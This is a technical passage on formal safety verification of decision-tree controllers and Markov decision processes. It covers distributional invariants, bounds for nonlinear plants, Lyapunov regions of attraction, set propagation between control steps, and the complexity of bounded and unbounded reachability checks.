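Some requirements limit the probability of being in certain states at each moment. Suppose every robot in a swarm has to cross a narrow passage, and no more than 10% of them may be inside it at once. The probability that a given robot ever enters the passage is 1, but the swarm can still meet the requirement if the robots cross at different times.

Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *MDPs as Distribution Transformers*, treat the list of state probabilities as the state of a new system. For a fixed tree, this system is deterministic, because the current probabilities determine the next ones. An inductive invariant is then a set of allowed distributions that contains the initial one and that no step leaves. The invariant is *affine* if linear inequalities in the probabilities describe it.

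The cart with unreliable brakes has such an invariant. At any time, let

- a be the probability that the tree has not yet issued its first braking command, or is issuing it in this step,
- w be the probability that the cart has ignored that command and is still at or below 7,
- f be the probability that the cart has passed 7.

The cart is otherwise at rest at or below 7. We want to prove f ≤ 0.1. This condition isn't inductive by itself, because f = 0 and w = 1 would lead to f = 1 in the next step. The stronger condition

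f + w + 0.1a ≤ 0.1

is inductive. Suppose the cart receives its first braking command in this step with probability m. Then a falls by m, the new w is 0.1m, and the old w is added to f. The sum on the left doesn't change. It equals 0.1 at the start, where a = 1, and since w and a can't be negative, f never exceeds 0.1. Here f counts every cart that has ever passed 7, so the invariant bounds the probability of failure for all time.

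Akshay and colleagues find such inequalities automatically with templates and Farkas' lemma. Their main example has three states, A, B and C. From A, the policy can stay or move to B. From B the system always moves to C, and from C it moves to A or stays, with probability ½ each. All three states start with probability ⅓, and the probability of C must never fall below ¼. A policy that always moves from A to B satisfies this requirement, but the requirement isn't inductive, because probabilities of ¾ for A and ¼ for C meet it and lead to ⅛ for C one step later. Adding the condition that A is never more likely than C completes the proof.

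Decision-tree policies can't meet some requirements of this kind. Suppose A starts with probability ¾ and B with ¼, and B's probability must stay at exactly ¼. The policy must then stay in A with probability ⅔ in the first step, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third, and so on, approaching 0. A tree that returns a fixed action for each state can't do this.

Deciding whether a distribution stays within given limits is hard even for a fixed Markov chain. The probability that a single run reaches a bad state can be computed in polynomial time, but an algorithm for the distribution question would also solve the Positivity problem from number theory, which asks whether a certain entry stays positive in all powers of a matrix. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve that problem. Akshay and colleagues therefore look only for affine invariants. If such an invariant exists together with a policy that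 depends only on the current state, their first algorithm is guaranteed to find such a pair once the template has enough inequalities. Their prototype solved five small models in 2 to 10 seconds each. However, restarting the solver on the same problem could increase the running time from seconds to hours, and on the three-state model they had to supply the correct values of eight of the 92 variables.

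*Certified Policy Verification and Synthesis for MDPs under Distributional Reach-avoidance Properties* (Akshay, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to swarms that must also reach a goal. In its grid worlds, at least 90% of the robots must be at the goal at some point, and until then no more than 10% may be in restricted cells at once. The proof combines an invariant with a function that is never negative on the invariant and falls by at least 1 in every step until the swarm reaches the goal.

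When given a policy, the tool found a proof for all seven test models. The largest, a 20 × 10 grid with 88 reachable states, took 68 seconds to write as constraints and 2 seconds to solve. When it also had to find the policy, the tool solved three of five models and ran out of time on the two largest grids. Verifying a finished decision tree is the easier task because the tree already specifies the policy.

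The size of these models doesn't depend on the number of robots, because they describe only the share of the swarm in each cell. For a small swarm, this share is an average. If ten robots move independently and each has a 10% chance of being in the passage, the expected number there is one, but the probability of two or more is about 26%.

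## Nonlinear and continuous-time systems

The formulas in the earlier sections need a piecewise linear plant, but most physical systems are not. For example, the torque from gravity on a tilted pole is proportional to the sine of its angle, and the pole moves continuously instead of in steps. A safety proof has to account for both. One way is to bound the nonlinear terms with linear functions and keep using a solver. Another is to compute enclosures of the reachable states directly.

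### The ten-step cart-pole proof

The cart-pole controller that Bastani and colleagues verified had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score in simulation. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete the ten-step safety proof described earlier.

However, the formula used the linear approximation s′ = As + Ba instead of the true equations of motion. An approximation can err in either direction, so the true system may fail where the linear one is safe. *OVERT* makes this objection to every method that verifies an approximate model without bounding its error.

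A safety proof for a linear approximation may not hold for the nonlinear system. Suppose x starts at 0.1, is updated at each step by x′ = x + x², and must satisfy x ≤ 1. Near 0 the square is tiny, so the linear approximation is x′ = x. In this approximation x never changes, and a solver can prove that it stays safe for all time. In the true system x reaches 0.61 after ten steps and passes 1 at step 12. Checking the approximation for ten steps would therefore give the right answer about the true system, but concluding from the proof that the true system is always safe would be wrong.

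The error in the ten-step cart-pole proof is probably harmless, because θ differs from sin θ by at most 0.0013 for angles up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). But small errors grow in an unstable system. A tree with constant actions gives two cart-poles the same push while their states are in the same leaf region, so it does nothing to bring slightly different states back together. In the standard cart-pole, a small difference in the pole's motion roughly doubles over ten steps. If both cart-poles received the same pushes for 200 steps, the difference would grow several million-fold.

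### Adding the error to the formula

To make the proof valid for the true system, we add an error term to the transition relation:

s′ = As + Ba + e,  with −εᵢ ≤ eᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every entry i.

The solver can choose any e within the limits at every step, as it chose the wind in the earlier cart example. If the true next state always differs from the linear one by at most εᵢ in each entry i, the formula covers every run of the real system, so an "unsatisfiable" result is a proof about that system.

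Such limits usually hold only in part of the state space. In the one-variable example, x² lies between 0 and 0.04 as long as 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.2. The formula must therefore treat leaving this range as a failure. If the solver finds no run that leaves it, the limits were valid at every step. For the cart-pole, the check must confirm that both the angle and the angular velocity ω stay within their assumed ranges, because the equations also contain ω².

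A constant error term is often too generous. Sloped bounds follow the curve more closely, and several pieces follow it better than one. The table shows how many steps each kind of bound can prove for x′ = x + x², starting at 0.1, with the requirement x ≤ 0.2:

| Upper bound on x² | Steps proved |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.2x | 3 |
| 0.1x up to x = 0.1, then 0.3x − 0.02 | 5 |

The true system also stays below 0.2 for exactly five steps, so no bound could prove more than five. But the last row adds a second piece to the plant, which can double the number of modes.

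Chang and colleagues use such bounds for mountain car, whose velocity changes with the cosine of the position. Where the cosine curves downwards, the straight line between two points on the curve is a lower bound, and the tangent halfway between them is an upper bound. With the constants in Schilling and colleagues' version of the problem, the rule is

v′ = v + 0.001(u − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3x),

where the action u is 0, 1 or 2. If one pair of lines covers all positions from −0.5 to 0, the bounds leave the velocity uncertain by up to 0.0006 per step, more than half of what the engine can contribute. If they only have to cover positions from −0.5 to −0.4, the uncertainty is below 0.000008.

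*OVERT* automates this for longer expressions. It breaks an expression into simple equations by naming the intermediate results. For sin(x² + y − log z), these could be a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b and d = sin c. Only a, b and d involve a nonlinear function, and each function has a single input, so the tool can bound them one at a time with piecewise linear curves. It rewrites a product xy as exp(log x + log y), after shifting both factors so they are positive.

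These bounds can cause false alarms, because a run can stay between the upper and lower curves without following the true curve. Bastani and colleagues suggested using piecewise linear bounds to remove the approximation from their cart-pole proof, but did not try them. The later tools mostly target neural networks, but the bounds describe only the plant, so a tree could replace the network. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) say that exact searches over such bounds, including OVERT's, often take too much computation to be practical. Their more compact encoding performed better than OVERT's verifier and a leading set-propagation tool on their benchmarks.

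The nonlinear problem is still hard with a tree, though. When Chang and colleagues put all the steps of their cart-pole problem into one formula, they could verify neither the networks nor the equivalent trees beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours).

### Stability and the region of attraction

Bastani and colleagues also looked for a result that holds without a time limit. A controller is *stable* if the system returns to its target state from every state in some region around it, called a *region of attraction*. Here the target state is an upright pole with the cart at rest in the centre.

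Their first cart-pole trees were not stable, and neither was the neural network they imitated, although both had perfect scores. The score only required that the pole didn't fall. No tree that always pushes with +1 or −1 can be stable in this sense, because it would push the cart away from the target as soon as the cart got there. They therefore trained a new tree, the one with two linear leaves mentioned earlier, to imitate a controller that computes its force from a model of the plant.

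A *Lyapunov function* can prove stability. It assigns a number V(s) to each state, which is 0 at the target, positive elsewhere in the region, and falls along every run there until the run reaches the target. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves similarly. Bastani and colleagues start with a function of the form V(s) = sᵀPs, choosing the matrix P so that V falls under the linear approximation. They then look for the largest limit ρ for which V still falls throughout the set V(s) ≤ ρ under a more accurate model, a polynomial of degree 5. With f(s) as the rate of change of the state, their condition is

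λ(s) · sᵀPf(s) + (ρ − V(s)) · ‖s‖² ≤ 0,  with λ(s) ≥ 0 for all s.

Inside the set, where V(s) < ρ, the second term is positive everywhere except at the target. The first term must therefore be negative, so V, whose rate of change is 2sᵀPf(s), is falling. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds ρ and the polynomial λ. Since P is already fixed, the condition contains none of the products of unknowns that were the main difficulty with templates earlier.

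The calculation took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75, which covers every state whose variables are all within 0.03 of the target. For comparison, a method that checks small cells of the state space one by one ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

The polynomial is still an approximation, though a much better one. For angles up to 0.2, a degree-5 polynomial matches the sine to within about three billionths. Bastani and colleagues point out that one could also bound the remaining error or rewrite the equations exactly as polynomials in new variables.

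### Why the leaf region matters

The Lyapunov calculation uses only the linear function in the leaf that contains the target, so it gives a region of attraction for a controller that uses this function everywhere. To get a region for the tree, Bastani and colleagues intersect that region with the leaf region. This step is not valid in general, because a run can start in the intersection and then leave the leaf. A different function then controls the system, and the Lyapunov argument no longer applies.

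Suppose a cart with position p and velocity v has to come to rest at 0, and the tree has the single test p ≤ 1. In the left leaf, the closed loop behaves like a spring with friction, with velocity changing at the rate −p − v. In the right leaf, the controller pushes the cart to the right, and velocity grows at the rate 1. The function

V = 1.5p² + pv + v²

falls at the rate p² + v² under the left leaf's rule, so with that rule alone, every state leads to the target. The intersection is then the whole left leaf region, p ≤ 1. But a cart at p = 0.9 with velocity 2 crosses p = 1 after about 0.05 seconds, and from then on it accelerates to the right forever.

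The safe alternative is a smaller set V(s) ≤ r that lies inside the leaf region. As DFKI-RIC Underactuated Lab's *Region of Attraction (RoA) estimation* notes, runs never leave a set of this form. In the example, the smallest value of V on the line p = 1 is 1.25, at v = −0.5, so the set V ≤ 1.25 fits inside the region. A run that starts in this set cannot cross p = 1, because V would have to rise above 1.25, and V only falls.

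This limit is easy to compute for a tree with single-variable tests. If the leaf requires sᵢ ≤ c with c > 0, the smallest value of V on that edge is

c² / (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

where (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of P. The calculation is similar for lower limits. We can take any r below the smallest of these values and below ρ. If the target lies exactly on an edge of the leaf region, no such set exists. The set must also exclude states in which the motor reaches its maximum force, because the linear function no longer applies there.

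Bastani and colleagues report neither P nor the threshold of their tree's test, so it is unclear how much of their region remains after this correction. The stated result may well be true if the threshold is far enough from the target. They suggest training trees to split far from the target, which would also enlarge the corrected region.

### Violations between control steps

The stability proof assumes that the controller adjusts the force continuously as the state changes. A digital controller usually measures the state once per *control period*, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement. A proof that checks only the measured states may not hold between measurements.

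Suppose a drone must stay below a height of 1. It is at 0.97, rising at 0.98 per second, and its rotors are off, so gravity reduces its upward velocity by 9.8 per second every second. After 0.2 seconds it is back at 0.97. If the control period is 0.2 seconds, both measurements are within the limit, but halfway between them the drone reaches 1.019. Verification with a formula that describes only the measured states would classify this run as safe.

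A simple remedy is to add a safety margin. Every moment is at most half a control period away from a measurement. If the drone never moves faster than 0.98 between measurements, its height can differ from the nearest measured height by at most 0.098, so it is enough to prove that all measured heights stay below 0.902. With such a wide margin, many safe controllers may fail the check. The formula also still needs a correct rule for the state after each period, and nonlinear differential equations rarely have a closed-form solution that gives one.

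### Propagating sets through the tree

Schilling and colleagues avoid both problems by computing an enclosure of all the states the system passes through, including those between measurements. They don't use an SMT solver. Starting from the set of start states, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compare the set with the tree's tests. If it crosses a threshold, split it there, so that each piece has a single action.
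2. For each piece, hold its action for one control period. Compute one enclosure of all the states visited during the period and another of the states at its end.
3. Continue from the enclosures at the end of the period.

If no enclosure from step 2 touches a bad state, the system is safe up to the chosen time limit. Contact with a bad state may be a false alarm.

The cart-pole tree from the first section tests θ ≤ −0.014 and then ω ≤ −0.201. Suppose the current set has θ between −0.02 and 0.01 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1. The first test splits this set in two. The piece with θ ≤ −0.014 gets the action −1. Every state in the other piece fails the second test, so the algorithm assigns +1 to the whole piece without splitting it. It then tracks each piece separately.

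For step 2, the algorithm uses *Taylor models*, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds its error. For example, the polynomial x² − x + 1 with the error interval from −0.5 to 0.5 represents all values within 0.5 of the polynomial for x between −1 and 1. Here, the polynomial also depends on time. Evaluating it over the whole control period gives a set that encloses all states reached during the period, and evaluating it at the end of the period gives the starting set for the next one.

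Taylor models can follow curved sets closely, but they are hard to cut at a threshold. The algorithm therefore replaces the set with the smallest box around it and cuts the box. This adds states outside the original set, which can cross further thresholds later and cause more splits. Schilling and colleagues identify this as the main source of error. Dividing the start set into smaller parts can help, because a smaller set is more likely to lie entirely on one side of a threshold.

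The algorithm can also prove safety for all time. If the states at the start of some period all lie in sets that it has already explored, they lead to no new behavior. When this holds for every remaining piece, the search has reached a *fixed point*, and the explored sets cover all future periods. These sets form an inductive invariant for the measured states, while the enclosures from step 2 cover the times between measurements. Comparing Taylor models is difficult, so the program looks for a fixed point only after a split, when the sets are boxes.

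### Four systems

Schilling and colleagues used a laptop to test the method on four systems. The running times in the paper's table differ from those in its text, so both appear here.

| System | Nodes in the tree | Time in the table | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 113 s | 112 s |
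| Mountain car | 9 | 7 s | 16 s |

The quadrotor, a drone with six state variables, had to follow a planned path for 30 control periods without leaving a safety corridor. Its decision tree imitates a neural network that other researchers had verified. To verify the network, those researchers had to divide the start set into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The tree could be verified from the whole start set at once, in a few minutes at most.

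For the cart-pole, the algorithm found a fixed point within 25 control periods, or half a second. This proves that the pole's angle always stays within 0.06 radians of upright. The paper gives this limit in degrees, but the unit must be radians because the start set includes angles up to 0.05 radians, or almost 3 degrees. The start set contains all the states that Bastani and colleagues used, plus some with a higher angular velocity.

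The proof for all time covers only the pole. The fixed point is in the angle and angular velocity, which is enough because neither the tree nor the pole's equations depend on the cart's position or velocity. But a controller that doesn't use the cart's position might let the cart drift off the end of a real track.

The equations printed in the paper and the slides also differ from the standard cart-pole model. Their formula for the pole's angular acceleration has the denominator 2/3 + (5/11)cos²θ. With the masses and pole length used in the other terms, the standard formula, which Chang and colleagues also print, would have 2/3 − (1/22)cos²θ. Near upright, the printed version makes the pole accelerate at only about 55% of the usual rate, both when it falls and when the cart's motion corrects it. If the software contains the same formula, the proof is valid for that slower pole but not for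 the standard one.

The acrobot is a chain of two links that must swing its free end up to a given height. The proof covers both trees, but only for starting angles that vary by about a thousandth of a radian around two positions. Mountain car is the only one of the four that moves in discrete steps. From starting positions between −0.505 and −0.445, the car always reached the top within 132 steps.

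Much of the speed comes from the structure of the tree, because a set often lies entirely in one leaf region, or in several with the same action, and then does not need to be split. Schilling and colleagues gave the same problems to a general tool for systems that switch between differential equations. On the cart-pole, it handled the first four control periods in 22 seconds and then got stuck at the first split.

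The size of the tree matters less than how often the sets cross its thresholds. Verifying the 177-node quadrotor tree was feasible, but a preliminary attempt on a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down failed.

### Boxes and zonotopes

VESPA, the system of König and colleagues that verifies and repairs trees, also propagates sets, but in discrete time. It represents them either as boxes or as zonotopes, the symmetric sets introduced earlier. Each handles one half of the work exactly:

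| | Cutting at a threshold | Applying a linear plant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Exact | Adds states |
| Zonotopes | Adds states | Exact |

If p and v both start between 0 and 1, and each step follows the rule p′ = p + v with v unchanged, the states after one step form a parallelogram. The smallest box around this parallelogram has p between 0 and 2, so it includes the state p = 2, v = 0, which no run can reach. A zonotope can represent the parallelogram exactly. But if the tree then tests p ≤ 0.5, the states that pass the test form a triangle. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so VESPA has to enclose the triangle in a larger set.

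König and colleagues use zonotopes for mountain car, where position and velocity are closely linked, and boxes for the cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often. To limit the number of sets, VESPA drops any set that lies inside another with the same last action, since the larger set already covers every run from the smaller one. It never merges two sets into a larger enclosure, which would save memory but add unreachable states.

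### High scores without safety proofs

König and colleagues first verified six cart-pole trees, three from VIPER and three trained directly by gradient descent. All six averaged at least 490 out of 500. A run failed if the pole tilted by more than about 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre. They used the same start set as Bastani and colleagues.

All six trees passed the ten-step check, but VESPA could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For one tree, the proof reached only 27 steps. A tree may be safe even when the proof fails, so König and colleagues also searched for failures by simulating runs from 100 million starting states. They found failing runs for two of the six trees, including the tree mentioned earlier that failed from only 12 of those states. Of all 21 trees they had extracted with VIPER, 20 failed within 200 steps. A ten-step proof is therefore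 weak evidence about the rest of a run, even when the model is accurate.

Retraining from the states that lead to failure made longer proofs possible. Over 48 runs with trees of depth 7, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same loop without those states reached 85.2. Retraining with the failure states took two rounds to reach an average of 85.1 steps, while the version without them took ten.

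The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, so these figures are lower bounds. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. The sets are also larger than necessary. Each step typically adds at most 0.02% to the width of a box, but even a tiny overlap with a neighbouring leaf region creates an extra piece with a different action. In 21 cases, König and colleagues took the part of the start set that led to the first reported failure and divided it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of those cases, every smaller box got past the step at which the failure had appeared.

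The longer proofs came with lower average scores, which fell from 496 to 423 with the failure states and to 477 without them. König and colleagues suggest that scores fell because the shorter training runs ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. But both versions had this limit, so it does not explain the difference between them. The median with the failure states was still 492, so most of the drop in that version's average came from a minority of runs with large losses.

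The cart-pole proofs are hard to compare directly, because they differ in much more than the number of steps:

| Proof | Tree | Model | Requirement | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 1 test | Linear, discrete steps | Pole near upright | 10 steps |
| Schilling and colleagues | 2 tests | Nonlinear, continuous time | Angle within 0.06 | All time |
| König and colleagues | Up to 127 tests | Nonlinear, discrete steps | Angle within 0.21, cart within 2.4 | At least 92.7 steps on average |

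König and colleagues say their proofs cover a period about nine times longer than earlier proofs for trees on this benchmark. That is true of the discrete-time proofs, but Schilling and colleagues found a fixed point that covers all time, though for a smaller tree and a requirement on the pole alone.

### Complete proofs for mountain car

Mountain car gave better results. König and colleagues divided the full range of start positions, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 16,384 slices and checked each one separately. The earlier proof by Schilling and colleagues covered 30% of this range. Before retraining, the trees provably reached the goal within 200 steps from only 55.7% of the slices on average. Retraining raised this share to 100% in 53 of 60 runs.

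False alarms were rare. In a coarser test with 1,024 slices per tree, 98.6% of the slices without a proof contained a starting state from which the car missed the goal. The average score rose from 84 to 92, so the proofs did not reduce it. This makes sense because the requirement and the score both favour reaching the goal quickly.

Retraining can change a tree's behaviour anywhere, so it may introduce new failures while removing old ones. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes individual actions instead. Its controllers are neural networks that a digital circuit can reproduce exactly. Like trees, these networks divide the state space into boxes with one action each. When the verifier reports a possible failure, the repair program searches backwards for boxes where a different action would keep the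 system safe, and changes the action only in those boxes.

The verifier also encloses the states between control steps and looks for a fixed point. On an adaptive cruise control problem, where a car must not hit the one in front, the verifier proved all five repaired controllers safe for all time, and their average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In another test, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the verifier could not rule out a failure after three steps. The program changed the action in 39 boxes and proved the resulting controller safe, which took 42 seconds in total. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller could actually fail in rare cases or the enclosure was just too large.

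## Why the checks stop scaling

Z3 checked 40 steps of toy Pong in under five seconds, but the one-formula checks of the nonlinear cart-pole never got past ten steps, and VESPA usually ran out of memory on the same system. The difficulty of a check depends on how many cases it has to distinguish and how many of them it can rule out together, so the horizon alone cannot explain the difference.

### Counting the cases

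Take a tree with L leaves, a plant with K linear pieces and a horizon of n steps. The formula stays fairly short. If it states the tree and the plant separately, it has n·(L + K) cases, or 40 × (16 + 15) = 1,240 for toy Pong. But a run visits one leaf region per step, so it can follow up to Lⁿ sequences of leaves, and up to (L·K)ⁿ sequences of modes:

| Check | Leaves | Plant pieces | Steps | Leaf sequences | Mode sequences |
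|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 3 nodes | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Toy Pong, 31 nodes | 16 | 15 | 40 | 16⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 240⁴⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹⁵ |

The dynamics along a single sequence of modes contain no "or", so a solver for linear inequalities can quickly tell whether a run can follow that sequence. A computer could easily check all 1,024 sequences for the cart-pole, but checking the leaf sequences for Pong would take more than 10³¹ years at a billion sequences per second.

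Adding leaves or plant pieces increases the base of this power, and lengthening the horizon increases the exponent. For a 16-leaf tree over 40 steps, either doubling the number of leaves or adding ten steps multiplies the count by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. An ensemble is worse, because b trees with L leaves each can behave like one tree with Lᵇ leaves.

This count does not depend directly on the number of state variables. Each extra variable makes the linear inequalities longer, which solvers handle well. Extra variables become a problem when a method divides the state space into cells, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 cells per variable, the cart-pole's four variables give 10⁸ cells and toy Pong's five give 10¹⁰.

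### Why a solver can still finish

Most of these sequences are contradictory. The controller for the cart that starts at rest between 0 and 1 is a tree with two leaves, so there are 2⁴⁰ leaf sequences over 40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, but only two can occur. If the cart starts at exactly 0, the controller uses the left leaf for seven steps and the right leaf from then on. From any other starting position in that range, it switches to the right leaf after six steps.

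A solver can rule out many sequences at once because each rule it learns includes only the choices that caused a contradiction, as Monniaux (2016) explains in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*. For example, the right leaf at step 0 would require p > 5, but the cart starts at 1 or below. The resulting rule involves one step and removes half of all sequences. The right leaf also cannot come directly before the left one, because the cart never moves backwards. The solver derives this from the two positions and the leaf that set the velocity, so the rule involves three steps and removes an eighth of all sequences.

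A rule about the leaves at j steps removes Lⁿ⁻ʲ sequences. In toy Pong, a single contradiction between two steps removes 16³⁸ sequences. A few thousand such rules can be enough to finish the proof.

### When each contradiction removes only one case

This stops working when a contradiction depends on every step. Consider a robot that moves in two stages per control step. Its tree tests a sensor reading that can take any value. At one leaf the robot moves 2 units and then 3, and at the other it moves 3 units and then 2. With m for the position between the two stages, the step is

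(r ≤ 0 ∧ m = x + 2 ∧ x′ = m + 3) ∨ (r > 0 ∧ m = x + 3 ∧ x′ = m + 2).

The robot moves 5 units per step whichever of the two leaves the tree reaches, so from x = 0 it can't be beyond 200 after 40 steps. But a solver that uses only the comparisons already in the formula doesn't add 2 and 3 until it has chosen a leaf. It chooses a leaf for every step, calculates a total of 200, and learns a rule that excludes only that sequence of leaves. Changing one leaf gives a sequence that the rule doesn't cover, so the proof needs 2⁴⁰ rules, one for each sequence.

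Hadarean, Horn and King (2015), in *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs*, give a general test for problems of this kind and apply it to two encodings of a problem about concurrent processes. One encoding is much smaller than the other for large problems, but both force every solver of the standard design to learn exponentially many contradictions. Their experiments with several solvers confirmed this. A shorter formula is therefore not necessarily easier to solve. Purely Boolean formulas can cause the same trouble, and Monniaux gives the example of the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon each. Any proof of this principle of the type these solvers produce has exponential length.

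For the robot, adding the inequality x′ ≤ x + 5 to the formula removes the difficulty. The solver proves it for a single step by checking two cases. If the formula includes it for all 40 steps, the solver can add up the inequalities and reach the contradiction without choosing any leaves.

### What the complexity theorems rule out

The theory distinguishes three versions of the problem, depending on how it treats the horizon.

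The formula for a bounded check grows with the horizon, which complexity theory models by writing the horizon in *unary*, as n marks. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) proves that deciding whether a run can reach a given region within this horizon is NP-complete for piecewise linear systems. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Here the certificate is the sequence of regions the run passes through, together with a start state that satisfies the resulting linear inequalities. The coefficients can grow over the run, but their number of digits grows only in proportion to the horizon, so the check stays fast. The paper assumes that the closed loop is continuous, which is usually false for a tree controller, but the proof that the problem is in NP doesn't need continuity.

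*NP-complete* also means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. One of these is subset sum, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target. A tree can encode it directly. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 with target 11, the system has three variables e₁, e₂ and e₃ that never change, a running total and a step counter. At step i, the tree tests eᵢ ≤ 0.5 and adds either nothing or the i-th number to the total. If a final total of 11 counts as bad, a failing run gives a solution, in this case 3 and 8. Every leaf sequence that follows the counter can occur, so the solver can't rule any of them out until it checks the total.

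Bazille and colleagues do this with only two state variables. One holds the step number and the total, and the other stores all the choices as digits. The general problem is therefore hard even with few dimensions. The theorem shows that a polynomial-time method for every such check would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody knows such a method. It does not show that the running time has to grow exponentially.

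A "safe" result has no comparable certificate in general, because it concerns every sequence. A short inductive invariant can serve as one.

A horizon of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the formula for it would contain a million copies of T. Schilling and colleagues proved that the reach-avoid problem for decision trees is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is written in binary, even if the plant only adds the action to the state (s′ = s + a). *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes.

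The paper's proof that the problem is in PSPACE uses a program that guesses a start state and simulates the run, storing only the current state and a step counter. A standard theorem removes the need for guessing. The proof that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE uses a tree that simulates a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, with a tape no longer than its input plus two end markers. One state variable holds each symbol on the tape, and two more hold the machine's internal state and its position. The tree's tests find the current internal state, position and symbol, and the leaf adds the differences that turn the old values into the new ones. Even the paper's tiny example, with three internal states, three tape cells and four symbols, allows 3 × 4³ × 3 = 576 configurations. A horizon of that length is enough, because a machine that has not accepted by then must be repeating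 earlier configurations.

The tree's size is the product of these three quantities, up to a constant factor, because the construction needs a leaf for each combination. In the example, that is 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves. The printed proof gives the sum instead, but the product is also polynomial, so the theorem still holds.

**No horizon.** Without a time limit, Schilling and colleagues proved that the problem is *undecidable* for the same simple plant, which means that no program can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses a machine with two counters and four kinds of instruction: add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, jump to another line if a counter is 0, and stop. Such machines can perform any computation, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Here is a short program:

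1. Add 1 to c₁.
2. If c₂ is 0, go to line 1.
3. Stop.

The matching controller has three state variables, c₁, c₂ and the line number k, and its leaves list what to add to them:

```
k ≤ 1 ?
├─ yes:  c₁ + 1,  k + 1
└─ no:   k ≤ 2 ?
         ├─ yes:  c₂ ≤ 0 ?
         │        ├─ yes:  k − 1
         │        └─ no:   k + 1
         └─ no:   k − 3
```

Only the stop instruction sets k to 0. If we define k = 0 as unsafe, the controller is unsafe exactly when the program stops. A general method for proving safety would therefore decide whether any given program stops. Schilling and colleagues make k = 0 the goal instead, but the argument is the same.

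This does not rule out a proof for a particular controller. The program above starts at line 1 with both counters at 0 and runs forever. The set "c₂ = 0, and k is 1 or 2" is an inductive invariant, because line 1 leads to line 2, which leads back to line 1. Three easy queries are enough to prove that k never reaches 0, even though c₁ grows without limit and no state ever repeats. The cart-pole proof by Schilling and colleagues, which covers all time, is a practical example.

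Undecidability implies that some safe controllers have no invariant expressible in linear arithmetic. If every safe controller had one, a program could decide safety by running bounded checks with ever longer horizons while also testing every formula as an invariant, since one of the two searches would always succeed.

Real controllers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, which makes the problem decidable again. Bazille and colleagues proved that if every step rounds the state to a fixed grid, the version without a time limit is PSPACE-complete. This helps little in practice, because four 32-bit variables give 2¹²⁸ possible states, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

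### Measured running times

The cheapest check of a tree involves neither a plant nor a horizon. To compute the Atari Pong margins mentioned earlier, Bastani and colleagues solved one linear program for each leaf with a different action and took the smallest distance. The cost grows with the number of leaves, not with a power of it:

| Policy for Atari Pong | Time per state |
|---|---|
| Tree with 769 nodes | Under 3 seconds |
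| Tree with 7,967 nodes | 36 to 40 seconds |
| Neural network, checked with Reluplex | 12 to 649 seconds, and one timeout after an hour |

The larger tree has about ten times as many leaves and took about 13 times as long. For trees with single-variable tests, even the linear programs are unnecessary. In the cart-pole tree from the first section, the upright state θ = 0, ω = 0 gets the action +1. The tree has two −1 leaves, one with its nearest edge at θ = −0.014 and the other at ω = −0.201, so the margin is the smaller distance, 0.014. A program can compute such distances for thousands of leaves almost instantly.

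Ensembles brought back the exponential growth. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) presented VoTE, an early tool that goes through the trees one by one and drops any combination of paths that contradicts itself, in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*. They trained ensembles to predict from six inputs whether two vehicles would collide. For each of 3,000 test cases, VoTE checked whether changing the inputs by up to 5% could alter the prediction. The table gives the total time in seconds, and its last column covers ensembles trained on a larger data set with random noise.

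| Ensemble | Maximum depth | Trees | Original data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 20 | 56 | 209 |
| Random forest | 10 | 25 | 286 | 904 |
| Random forest | 20 | 20 | 367 | 7,640 |
| Random forest | 20 | 25 | 2,520 | 53,387 |
| Gradient boosting | 10 | 20 | 26 | 44 |
| Gradient boosting | 10 | 25 | 69 | 142 |

Adding five trees made the forests take four to seven times as long to check. The noisy data produced forests with fewer short branches, and the slowest check took almost 15 hours. Still, 25 full trees of depth 20 would have 2⁵⁰⁰ path combinations, so VoTE must have discarded nearly all of them.

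VoTE can rule out a combination of paths through different trees only when their tests contradict each other, which requires the trees to test the same variable. For example, "x ≤ 0" in one tree contradicts "x > 5" in another. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani saw the effect on images of handwritten digits, whose 784 inputs left fewer contradictions to exploit. VoTE could list all the combinations for up to four trees of depth 10, but with five trees, they stopped it after 72 hours.

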